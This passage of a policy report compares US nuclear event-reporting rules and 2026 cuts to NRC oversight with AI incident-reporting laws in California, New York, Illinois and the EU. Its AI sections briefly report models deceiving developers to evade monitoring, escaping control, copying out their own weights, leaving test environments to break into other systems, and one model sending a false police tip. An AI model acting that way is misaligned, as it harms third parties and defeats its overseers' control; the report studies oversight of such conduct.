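| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

The total, which includes security, falls by 38 per cent, though *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes this as a cut in safety inspection resources. Without security, the cut is about 37 per cent, and the inspections listed as reactor safety fall by 30 per cent. The last group in the table, which includes checks on how licensees handle their own problems and events, falls by 49 per cent.

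The staff had proposed a new 175-hour engineering inspection every year, but the commissioners ordered it every three years (NRC, *Staff Requirements*, 2026). Engineering inspections would average about 58 hours a year, down from 280. This matters for unreported faults because these inspections look for hidden design flaws in safety systems, which may not show up until an accident.

The commissioners also kept a team inspection of licensees' corrective action programmes, the systems in which plants record and fix problems. The NRC staff had wanted to hold it only when there was cause for concern. It will now happen every three years. According to Obadina and Siwy's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, it will have two inspectors and cover one subject, down from four of each. An event that plant staff recorded but wrongly judged not reportable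 would probably be in a corrective action programme, so this inspection is one of the better chances to find it.

The NRC will also record fewer of the problems its inspectors find. Under the new criteria, a problem with a safety system normally goes into an inspection report only if it had an actual effect, for example by making equipment inoperable. If an error reduces a safety margin but the equipment still counts as operable, the inspector treats it as minor. The licensee must still correct it, but the public loses a record of small faults that might have shown a pattern. The change drew a formal objection from within the NRC staff.

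The staff's case for the cuts is that plants have become safer. Accident precursors have fallen by about 60 per cent in 25 years, and reactor trips have averaged about half as many a year since 2020 as in the first five years of the present system. The trip figures are good evidence because trips are hard to miss or hide. The precursor figures are somewhat weaker because the NRC identifies precursors partly from licensees' own reports. Serious inspection findings have also dropped sharply, but a problem can become a finding only if inspectors notice it.

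The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* says that two resident inspectors will remain at each operating plant. That preserves the daily check, but the inspectors will take on some work that regional office specialists used to do, and the commissioners ordered extra training for them. Before the vote, an NRC employee told CNN that inspectors had found things the plants had missed, including some "significant safety findings".

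According to the staff paper, inspectors may miss some hidden problems without large teams examining a plant's design in depth, and fewer inspection hours could delay the discovery of early signs that safety is getting worse. The NRC plans to finish reviewing the changes by December 2028, and the commissioners have allowed the staff to increase inspections again if safety declines significantly. Until then, the agency will depend more on licensees to find and report their own faults.

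## Reports that were withdrawn or not needed

Licensees sometimes telephone the NRC about an event and work out days later that they didn't have to. They can then retract the notification. A shift manager who is unsure whether the rule covers an event may also report it to be safe, and the report may stand because nobody checks later. Other calls are clearly required but lead to nothing, such as one about a sea turtle in a water intake.

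More time to think would prevent many of the cautious reports, and clearer wording would prevent many of the mistaken ones. The NRC has to change the rule to stop required reports that it has no use for. Since 2018 the industry has argued that all non-emergency telephone reports fall into this last group.

### Why a short deadline produces retractions

The time limit for phoning in a report often runs out before engineers know what happened. In comments to the NRC for the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that promotes new reactors, former NRC resident inspector Rani Franovich (2023) wrote that control room operators spent a lot of effort comparing readings with the reporting criteria. With four or eight hours to decide, they frequently chose to report. Franovich added that licensees retracted many of these reports once they'd had time to collect all the information.

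A simple calculation shows why a careful licensee would call before it knows whether an event is reportable. Let *c* be the cost of making a call, *m* the cost of missing one that was due, and *p* the probability that the event is reportable. The licensee should call whenever *p* is greater than *c*/*m*. If a call costs $1,000 in staff time and a missed deadline costs $20,000 in trouble with the regulator, the licensee should call about anything with more than a 5 per cent chance of being reportable. If the engineers put the chance at 30 per cent when the time is up, the licensee will call, and it will retract about seven in ten such calls. With another day, the engineers might have settled most of those cases without a call.

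So some retractions are a sign that the deadline is working. A licensee that never retracted a report might be waiting until it was certain, which would delay its reports of the events that mattered. A retraction also doesn't prove that the report was unnecessary. For example, NRC staff disagreed with the licensee that withdrew its report of a reactor trip on the grounds that the operators had only been following a procedure.

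The NRC staff accepted that longer deadlines would reduce retractions, because licensees would have time to rule events out "rather than preemptively submitting a notification", but they expected the saving to be marginal. They gave no figure for retractions, but said that the rates had fallen in recent years for every criterion they wanted to abolish.

### How often licensees call

To estimate what those criteria cost, the staff used the calls recorded in an internal NRC database from 2000 to 2022, including those that licensees later retracted. They divided the average for each criterion by the number of operating reactors. The table gives the results, with the four safety functions added together. It also shows which criteria the staff proposed to drop in 2024 and which the NRC kept in Part 53, its newer licensing framework.

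| Reason for the call | Calls per reactor per year | Staff proposal, 2024 | Part 53 | Written report (LER) also due under current rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency departure from the technical specifications | 0.005 | Keep | Kept | Yes |
| Start of a required shutdown | 0.171 | Keep | Kept | Yes, if completed |
| Real demand for emergency core cooling | 0.045 | Drop | Left out | Yes |
| Trip of a critical reactor | 0.466 | Keep | Kept | Yes |
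| News release or notice to another agency | 0.527 | Drop | Left out | No |
| Seriously degraded plant | 0.138 | Keep | Kept | Yes |
| Dangerous unanalyzed condition | 0.262 | Keep | Kept | Yes |
| Other safety systems starting on a valid signal | 0.478 | Drop | Left out | Yes |
| Safety function that could have failed | 0.743 | Drop | Left out | Yes |
| Contaminated person taken to an outside medical facility | 0.032 | Drop | Left out | No |
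| Major loss of emergency capability | 0.778 | Drop | Kept | No |

The figures add up to about 3.6 calls per reactor per year, or one every 14 weeks. The true number may be a little lower, because one call can cite several criteria. For instance, a reactor in Connecticut tripped twice in April 2020, and the licensee reported each trip under two criteria.

More than a third of the total comes from news releases and the loss of emergency equipment such as sirens and communications. Neither gives much information about the condition of the reactor. The criteria the staff wanted to drop account for 2.6 of the 3.6 calls. About half of those 2.6 have no matching LER, so under the proposal licensees would have stopped reporting those events to the NRC. For the other half, the first formal report to the NRC would have been the LER, up to 60 days after discovery.

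### Clearer guidance reduced one kind of report

Licensees call the NRC most often about major losses of emergency capability, and they once made hundreds of these calls a year, according to the agency's *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* (2021). In September 2014 the NRC endorsed an industry guideline that described which losses were serious enough to report. The number of calls then fell to between 50 and 60 a year, although the regulation hadn't changed.

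This is the best evidence in the NRC's record that vague criteria cause unnecessary reports. It isn't conclusive, because some of the reports that stopped could have covered losses the NRC would have wanted to know about. But an easy change produced a large drop, while the industry was still free to ask for guidance on its other complaints. One commenter on the 2018 petition told the NRC that words such as "seriously", "significantly" and "could" led to strenuous debates within companies and between companies and the agency.

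The same criterion had produced hundreds of calls a year but left out one of the failures that would matter most in an attack. Daniel Mills, a senior resident inspector, pointed out in his own comment to the NRC that licensees had to report losing the ability to call out from a plant but didn't have to report losing the ability to receive calls. In 2020 the licensee at Davis-Besse told him about a loss of incoming calls only as a courtesy. If an aircraft threatens a plant, the NRC may have as little as 10 to 15 minutes to act, and it can't use a backup line if it doesn't know that the main one has failed.

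### What the calls cost

The staff concluded that dropping the criteria would save a net $3.7 million over the remaining life of the reactor fleet at a discount rate of 7 per cent, or $4.7 million at 3 per cent. They also ran a simulation 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs, and 90 per cent of the results at the 7 per cent rate fell between $1.6 million and $6.1 million.

These sums are small. The net saving before discounting is $8.1 million over the 1,431 reactor-years of future operation in the NRC staff's analysis, or about $5,700 per reactor per year. Licensees would get about $2,600 of that.

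The hours in the staff's cost table also look wrong. The table lists 100 hours of licensee time for each notification avoided, at $129 an hour. For about 3,700 notifications, that would come to $48 million, but the table gives $4 million, or roughly eight hours each. For the NRC's own time, it lists 104 hours, while the total implies about ten. The lower figures are more believable, because the staff elsewhere allowed a licensee only four hours to report that a contaminated person had gone to an outside medical facility.

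Even the $4 million may be too high. The staff based it on the average since 2000, but the 2017 to 2022 data they used elsewhere in the analysis showed only 2.3 non-emergency calls of all kinds per reactor per year. If that is the current rate, a rule change can't eliminate 2.6 calls per reactor per year.

However, the staff's cost estimate covered the calls that licensees made but not the effort spent on events that turned out not to need one. A commenter on the petition estimated that each licensee carried out 30 to 40 such evaluations a year. At only two hours each, they would take 60 to 80 hours a year, compared with about 21 hours for 2.6 calls at eight hours each. The comparison is rough, since a licensee may run several reactors and dropping six criteria wouldn't end every evaluation. But it suggests that most of the work under a reporting rule may be deciding whether to report. Entergy,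 which runs several plants, made a similar point to the NRC, saying that a possible report could involve several people at the plant and at headquarters, who challenge the first decision whether it is to report or not.

The staff considered replacing the eight-hour call with an LER for cases involving contaminated people. They estimated that an LER would take a licensee 80 hours, 20 times as long as the call, and rejected the idea.

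### Picking out the reports that matter

Since 1979, the NRC has used its Accident Sequence Precursor programme to find the most important LERs. Staff screen the reports and use a computer model of the plant to estimate how close an event came to damaging the reactor core. They count an event as a precursor if the probability of core damage, given what had happened, was at least one in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it was at least one in a thousand.

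For equipment that was broken but not needed, the staff calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. Suppose a broken pump raises a plant's risk of core damage by 1 in 10,000 per year. Three days out of service adds a probability of 0.0001 × 3/365, or about 0.8 in a million, so the fault isn't a precursor. Five days adds about 1.4 in a million, so it is one. This is one reason the NRC requires licensees to estimate how long failed equipment was unavailable.

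Most LERs fall below the threshold, but they can still be useful. A failed relay may add almost no risk at one plant and still be the first sign of a bad batch at ten others. The NRC also can't tell in advance which events will meet the threshold, because the risk calculation depends on details in the LERs. If the rule required reports only of precursors, each licensee would have to do the calculation first, and those that had misunderstood the event would be the most likely to get it wrong.

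The NRC can't run this test on telephone reports, which arrive within hours and contain little detail. Their value depends on whether NRC staff act sooner because of the call, and the NRC and the industry disagree about how often that happens.

### The industry's petition

The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), which represents the companies that run US reactors, petitioned the NRC in August 2018 to abolish all telephone reports of non-emergency events. It argued that licensees already tell the resident inspectors about these events, that the formal calls distract key staff while they deal with a problem, and that the public can read the LER later. It also claimed that none of these calls in almost 40 years had led the NRC to act within four or eight hours to protect the public. Of the 16 comments the NRC received, 11 supported the petition, all from NEI and licensees.

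In the NRC's *Petition for Rulemaking and Rulemaking Plan on Immediate Notification Requirements* (2020), the staff rejected the first argument. Licensees don't have to tell the resident inspector about events, so they could stop without the agency's knowledge, and the NRC couldn't enforce a voluntary practice. Inspectors also go home, while the Operations Center always has someone on duty. The NRC later pointed out that if it relied on inspectors and a reactor tripped on a Friday night, it might not find out until Monday morning. The staff added that if inspectors had to pass the news on, the NRC would be admitting that it still needed the reports and would only be moving the work to its own employees.

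The argument about distraction was stronger, and the NRC partly accepted it. Some criteria take almost no thought to apply. A company knows, for example, whether it is issuing a news release. Others, such as the one for unanalyzed conditions, can take much longer to assess. NEI weakened its case by calling the news-release reports "courtesy calls", and the NRC replied that such calls could hardly be much of a burden.

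The NRC reported carrying out 140 inspections in response to events from 2006 to 2018. The average number fell from about 14 a year in the first seven years to about seven a year in the last six, with four in 2018. NEI said the agency sent inspection teams for only 1 per cent of non-emergency events. If about 100 reactors each made 3.6 calls a year, licensees would have made roughly 4,700 calls over the 13 years, so an inspection followed at most about 3 per cent of them.

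The NRC answered that it uses the calls in other ways. Its officers tell the relevant staff about important events by telephone, usually within an hour. Its regional offices assess some events and occasionally send extra inspectors without starting a special inspection. After both reactors at the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland tripped in 2015, the NRC decided within about a day to start a special inspection. In January 2015, a winter storm cut off outside power to the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts and the reactor tripped. About ten hours later, the licensee made a second report, describing complications and failed safety equipment. The NRC then began monitoring the plant from its response center, even though the event didn't meet the criteria for an emergency.

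These cases show that the calls sometimes lead to prompt action. They don't show that the NRC needs every criterion, because both events began when a running reactor tripped. The duty to report worsening conditions during an event would probably also have covered the second Pilgrim report.

### The 2024 proposal to drop six criteria

In July 2021 the commissioners told the staff to work on a new rule, but barred them from shifting the job of gathering, checking and passing on information from licensees to resident inspectors. The staff also had to stop work if the costs outweighed the benefits or if the NRC would lose too much awareness of what was happening at plants.

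NRC staff sent the commissioners their draft, *Proposed Rule* (2024), on 10 June 2024. It would have removed six reporting criteria and let licensees submit most of the remaining non-emergency reports online. The staff said the six criteria covered events that weren't important to safety, that didn't need prompt action, or that the NRC would learn about in other ways.

This partly reversed the NRC's position in 2021, when it said that it might need to act immediately after a major loss of emergency capability, and that reports of news releases and contaminated people kept it informed about matters of high public interest. All three criteria were now listed for removal. The staff acknowledged that headquarters and the public would hear about some events later. The NRC posts calls on its website by the next business day, and events that no longer required a call wouldn't appear there. But the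 staff thought that ordinary inspections and LERs would keep the agency well enough informed.

The effect would be largest for broken safety equipment. In the example of the coolant injection controller that fails on 1 March, the licensee would normally no longer have to call within eight hours and would only have to file the LER by 30 April. The resident inspector would probably notice before then, but the licensee wouldn't have to tell anyone that day.

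Staff members made at least two formal objections, possibly both from the same person, since the paper doesn't name them. One objector refused to concur, arguing that the change conflicted with the agency's principle of openness and would in practice shift the reporting burden to resident inspectors. The objector also said that the staff hadn't shown how the NRC could make up for the lost awareness without relying on those inspectors, and hadn't fully considered new reactor designs. If the points about inspectors are right, the draft broke the commissioners' first condition. The staff answered that inspectors wouldn't have to do anything beyond their existing duties.

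Mills had given a reason to doubt that answer a year earlier. He expected managers to want prompt news of these events even if no rule required it, so inspectors would have to spend more time finding out for themselves. The staff's case has also weakened since 2024, because it relied on routine inspections and the commissioners have now cut the hours for those inspections by more than a third.

The second formal objection, an "alternate view", proposed a compromise in which the NRC would keep the criteria for emergency core cooling, other safety systems and safety functions, but consider giving licensees more than eight hours to report. The NRC would also keep the criterion for lost emergency capability unchanged, or at least consult the states further before dropping it.

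Mills had suggested something similar. The licensee at his plant told him that its main concern was the deadline, and it wasn't asking for the reports to end. With 24 hours, two shifts could share the work and nobody would have to write a report in the early morning. The staff's analysis found that longer deadlines would cost a net $643,000, mostly because licensees would still have to write every report while everyone paid to set up the new online system. That calculation counts an hour of staff time the same at 03:00 during a repair as at 14:00 the next day, so it leaves out much of the benefit to an industry that had complained of distraction.

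### What the states do with the reports

State officials also use the calls, and the staff's first analysis treated the effect on them as negligible. Connecticut's Nuclear Energy Advisory Council (2022), which state law set up to advise on the safety of the state's nuclear plants, replied with a list of 19 non-emergency reports from 2015 to 2021 and what the state did about each.

The state acted on some reports. After two reports of water containing tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, officials had samples from public water systems tested, told local health departments and later checked that the leak had been repaired. The licensee had reported both under the news-release criterion, which the staff wanted to drop. When a reactor tripped, the state warned its air monitoring division, because the loss of nuclear power could increase air pollution from other sources.

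Seven of the 19 reports concerned safety functions that could have failed, and these had little effect. For four, the only action listed is that officials notified the council. The other three led to a briefing for emergency staff or a talk with the resident inspector. Connecticut's list is therefore good evidence for keeping reports of leaks, but fairly weak evidence that the state needs to hear about every inoperable system within hours.

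The council made a different case for those reports. It had noticed licensees repeatedly reporting the same equipment, including emergency diesel generators and backup feedwater pumps, and had raised these patterns with the licensee and the NRC in public meetings. A 60-day LER, if one was due, would show such patterns about as well as a call. The council agreed that some events don't need immediate attention, and asked the NRC to include any category it removed in some other public report.

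New York pointed out that the staff had justified dropping the required call about emergency core cooling partly because the criterion for other safety systems covered the same events, but had proposed dropping that criterion too. Vermont, where the only power reactor has closed, warned that its agreement with the plant's owner relies on the NRC's list, so the state might not be notified either if the federal duty to call ended.

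The staff later added state costs of about $250,000, after discounting, to the analysis. They assumed that Connecticut and Vermont would write their own rules, and that the Millstone plant in Connecticut would keep making all its current reports. So a federal rule meant to reduce the burden on licensees might save that plant nothing on these reports.

### The 2026 reforms

The commissioners seem never to have voted on the 2024 draft. NRC's *Staff Requirements Memoranda (SRM) for 2024 Commission Papers*, a list of their decisions updated on 12 June 2026, has no entry for it. By then the agency had merged the draft into a larger project, "Regulatory Enhancements for Reactor Licensing, Decommissioning, and Operational Oversight", and closed the draft's file, according to NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026). The larger project carries out Executive Order 14300, President Trump's 2025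 order to reform the NRC.

The merger brought the due date for the final rule forward from February 2028 to 23 November 2026. The proposal has run late. In February the NRC planned to publish it on 7 May, but by April the date in Health Physics Society's *NRC Proposed Rules* (2026) was 5 June. According to Hale's account of the September proposal, the public will have 30 days to comment, compared with the 60 days the staff had planned for the 2024 draft. If the November date holds, the NRC will have only a few weeks to consider the comments.

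Another proposal under the same order would drop some reporting requirements and extend some deadlines for fuel plants and other sites that handle nuclear material, according to Power Magazine. A separate 550-page proposal would revise reactor licensing. *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (Nuclear News, 2026) summarises its 17 main provisions. None covers event reports, but one would offer companies alternative quality assurance rules that remove NRC oversight of suppliers "when appropriate". If the NRC inspects fewer suppliers, it will rely more on their own defect reports under Part 21.

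The NRC has already adopted a shorter list of reporting criteria for reactors licensed under Part 53. The rule, set out in eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating commercial nuclear plants*, omits five of the six criteria that the staff wanted to drop in 2024. It keeps the sixth, for a major loss of emergency capability, as the staff's alternate view had recommended for existing plants. The five omitted criteria account for half of all non-emergency calls recorded for existing reactors.

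Under a Part 53 criterion with no equivalent in the older rule, a licensee must also call within four hours of an unplanned movement, change of state or chemical reaction involving a significant amount of radioactive material inside the plant. The criterion seems meant for new designs, some of which use liquid fuel that could leak into the wrong part of a plant or solidify in a pipe. The older criteria assume solid fuel in metal cladding, so a licensee could have had trouble deciding which of them applied to such an event.

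The rules for older plants and for plants licensed under Part 53 have the same deadlines of one, four and eight hours, the same three-year limit on past events, and the same duty to report plant behavior "that is not understood" while an event continues. But until the NRC finishes the wider reform, two neighbouring plants could have different duties after the same failure. If a cooling system with no built-in backup failed at both, the older plant would have to call the NRC within eight hours, while the Part 53 plant would have to call only if the failure met another criterion, such as leaving the plant seriously degraded.

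## What AI developers must already report, and how fast

Reactor licensees in the United States answer to one national regulator, but there is no federal reporting law for AI developers. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* describes several bills in Congress that would require incident reports, but none had become law by late November 2026. The binding duties come from California, New York, Illinois and the European Union, and most apply only after someone has been hurt.

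### State laws on critical safety incidents

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An amendment the governor signed in March 2026 brought the act closer to California's law, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois then passed SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes its core requirements as substantially the same as those of the other two laws.

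All three laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model, which means a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The definitions are nearly identical. In the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the formal name of SB 315, an incident is any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are enough to run a copy), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
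2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke the behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control.

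California gives AI developers 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. New York's reports go to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, and Illinois's go to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

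The reports can be very short. Illinois requires the date, a plain description and the reasons the event qualifies, and its reporting form must also cover whether the incident involved internal use of the model. California's law lists the same four items, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. Unlike a nuclear licensee event report, these reports don't have to explain the cause, how staff found the problem or what the developer will do to prevent a repeat. In New York and Illinois, a developer may amend its first report if it learns more, but doesn't have to.

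Any frontier developer in Illinois must report incidents, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million face a civil penalty for failing to do so, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A smaller developer therefore cannot be fined for failing to report, much like a supplier under Part 21 whose officers never heard about a defect.

The start date of the Illinois duty is also a little unclear. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027, while Davis Wright Tremaine lists incident reports among the duties that begin in 2028. The act sets the 2028 date for safety frameworks and audits, and its section on incidents gives no separate date, so 2027 looks more likely.

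### When each state's clock starts

Illinois counts its 72 hours from when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. New York's original act used similar words, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. But Greek News USA's article on the signing, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, describes 72 hours from "determining" that an incident occurred. The difference matters because a company can delay making a determination more easily than it can delay learning the facts.

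California's enacted law gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, but doesn't define discovery. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) also counts the 15 days from discovery, while a California Assembly analysis of the bill counted them from the incident itself.

Suppose an engineer notices odd entries in a model's activity log on 1 March 2027. On 3 March she learns that the model had escaped the company's control and that somebody was injured as a result. On 10 March the company's lawyers conclude that this was a critical safety incident. Assuming the danger has passed, the report is due in Illinois by 6 March. If New York counts from the lawyers' conclusion, its deadline is 13 March. California's could be 16, 18 or 25 March, depending on which of the three days counts as discovery.

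None of these deadlines helps if the developer doesn't notice the incident. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and Anthropic didn't detect it until late September. A broken standby pump at a reactor can also go unnoticed, but the NRC requires licensees to test the pump regularly.

### Regular summaries of internal risk

California and Illinois also require large developers to send the state a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from using their own models internally. New York has two reporting channels too, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The internal-use summaries are the only regular reports US law requires about models still inside the company.

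The summaries are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, which quotes the California law. Illinois requires the developer to give the state any alternative schedule in writing, and the state must limit access to the summaries to staff who specifically need them.

The duty covers only assessments, so a developer that hasn't assessed a model since its last summary has nothing new to send, even if the model has changed. Both states do require the developer to publish a framework that describes how it assesses and manages risks from internal use, and Illinois can fine a large developer for not following its own framework. But the developer largely decides when an assessment is due. The NRC has a similar problem with licensees that investigate less and therefore find less to report.

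### Compute notices and incident deadlines in the European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model reaches the threshold for "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has reached it once training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the state laws. The notice is due without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the developer knows that it will. The developer can argue in the same notice that its model poses no systemic risk. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so they can usually predict when a model will cross the compute threshold.

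Article 55 of the Act requires developers of these models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, part of the Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. It sets no number of days, only "without undue delay". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) fills the gap with four deadlines:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
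- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights or a model copying out its own weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights

The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that a reasonable suspicion is enough, so the developer can't wait for proof that the model caused the harm. The developer must update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. These follow-up duties are much closer to the NRC's system than anything in the state laws.

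The Code is voluntary, but companies benefit from following it because EU regulators will presume that they comply with the Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A developer that doesn't sign must still report serious incidents and show in some other way that it does so properly.

The EU has separate reporting deadlines for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in medical devices or hiring. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* gives a general limit of 15 days, with two days for the most urgent cases. These reports go to national market authorities and concern finished products, so they have little bearing on a model used only inside the company that developed it.

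### The White House accord and federal guidance

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee that oversees the work.

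The accord commits companies to monitor their models' capabilities during training, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. A company that kept this promise would probably notice a sudden gain in one of those fields. But the results go to its own board committee. The companies didn't promise to report anything to the government, and the accord has no deadlines or penalties. It also has no government-appointed auditor and no common test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

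An earlier executive order, from June 2026, asks companies for about a month of access to advanced models before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). That arrangement is also voluntary. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, joined a letter urging the president to publish the confidential framework behind the arrangement.

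Federal officials became more specific in October. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The Force put a defense official in charge of designing the disclosure process. Congress had passed no law to back the demand.

Soon afterwards the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued voluntary guidance. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A "control near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk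 of such an incident. Developers can report both to the three agencies, and the agencies ask them to preserve logs, find root causes and strengthen controls before restarting a system.

This voluntary guidance could become enforceable through Illinois law. SB 315 lets developers follow a designated federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's own requirements, and a developer that chooses this option and doesn't comply violates the state act. The federal document would have to be roughly as strict as SB 315 on incident reports, or stricter, and require independent audits, so the October guidance may not qualify.

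### The rules side by side

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Counted from | Recipient | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR 50.72 | Listed reactor event or condition | 1, 4 or 8 hours | Usually occurrence | NRC Operations Center | NRC posts calls online |
| 10 CFR 50.73 | Listed reactor event or condition | 60 days | Discovery | NRC | NRC publishes reports |
| 10 CFR Part 21 | Defect that could create a substantial safety hazard | 60 days to evaluate, 5 working days to tell an officer, 2 days to notify | Completed document identifying the deviation | NRC | Generally public; NRC protects the identity of people who report |
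| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Discovery | Office of Emergency Services; police or similar if imminent | Closed to public records requests |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Determining that an incident occurred, per coverage of the signing | Office in the Department of Financial Services; police or similar if imminent | Office may share reports with other agencies |
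| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Facts that support a reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and attorney general; police or similar if imminent | Closed to public records requests |
| Internal-use summaries (California, Illinois) | Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every 3 months or another reasonable schedule | Calendar | Same state agencies | Confidential |
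| EU AI Act, compute notice | Model meets the systemic-risk threshold | 2 weeks | Meeting the threshold, or knowing that the model will | European Commission | Commission lists the models but protects trade secrets |
| EU AI Act, incidents | Serious incident | Without undue delay | No fixed point | AI Office and national authorities | Authorities must protect trade secrets |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Awareness of the model's involvement | AI Office and national authorities | As under the AI Act |

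### Harm, near misses and facts about a model

Three of the four state incident types require actual harm. If a thief copies a model's weights and nobody is injured, the developer doesn't have to report the theft under the first type, however dangerous the model is. The state laws also don't clearly cover a model that leaves its test environment and breaks into another company's computers, as several did in 2026, if nobody is hurt and the model doesn't deceive its developer.

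The Code of Practice covers some of these cases, since a cybersecurity breach can be a serious incident even if no one is injured. Otherwise, the EU's definition of a serious incident mostly depends on harm.

The deception trigger in the state laws is the nearest they come to requiring reports of near misses. It doesn't require that anyone be hurt, but the model must have done something that the developer judges to show a materially higher risk. According to Mondaq, New York's original act went further by covering events that suggested a model could cause critical harm, such as a model acting without a user's request. The amended act replaced that wording with the California-style definition. Today only the voluntary federal guidance covers near misses in general, while the nuclear rules have long required reports of conditions that "could have prevented" a safety function.

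The EU's compute notice works rather like a limit in a reactor's technical specifications, because a company only has to count a model's training operations and compare the total with a set number. But that total doesn't measure what the model can do. Better tools or instructions can make a model far more capable without adding any training operations.

### A jump inside the company

None of these rules requires a developer to file a report just because an internal model's capability has jumped. Suppose the internal model in the earlier example becomes good at breaking into computers on 11 January 2027. If the model hasn't misused this skill, the developer has no critical safety incident to report. If the developer sent its last internal-use summary on 4 January, the next is due on 4 April, 83 days after the jump. That summary has to mention the jump only if the developer has assessed the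 risk by then.

The EU's compute notice wouldn't reveal a capability jump either if the model had already crossed the threshold. A developer that has signed the Code must update its safety report to the AI Office when new training or tools materially change the abilities of a model already on the market. This is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring a report of a capability jump, but an unreleased model has no safety report to update. The state laws likewise require a public transparency report only when a developer makes a new or substantially modified model available to others.

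In Illinois, the state could learn of a capability jump by two indirect routes. A large developer could promise in its published framework to notify the state whenever a model crosses a capability threshold, and the state could then fine it for breaking that promise. But the developer writes the framework and can change it. An employee responsible for managing these risks may also tell the state about a specific and substantial danger, with protection from retaliation, so she could report a jump that her employer had no duty to report.

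### Reports filed so far

As of early December 2026, California doesn't appear to have published any figures on SB 53 reports, and the European Commission doesn't appear to have published any for the EU. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary, and the first is due on 1 January 2027. New York's first is due a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and Illinois must publish its first by 1 January 2029. California's and Illinois's summaries will combine and anonymise the incidents.

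Until then, the public can't tell whether the test incidents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed in 2026 also led to state reports. California shares incident reports with legislators and the governor, sometimes with parts removed, but not with people who file records requests (CalMatters, 2025). Secrecy may make companies more candid, because a frank account of what engineers knew and when could help somebody sue them. The European Commission has tried to reduce the fear of lawsuits by stating that a report is no admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But secrecy also prevents the kind of checking that the NRC's published reports allow. For example, auditors have searched those reports for defects that licensees hadn't reported.

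*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53's first year, concludes that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. An official count of zero would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that developers failed to report or that nobody had been hurt.

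## Defining a jump in internal AI capability as a reportable event

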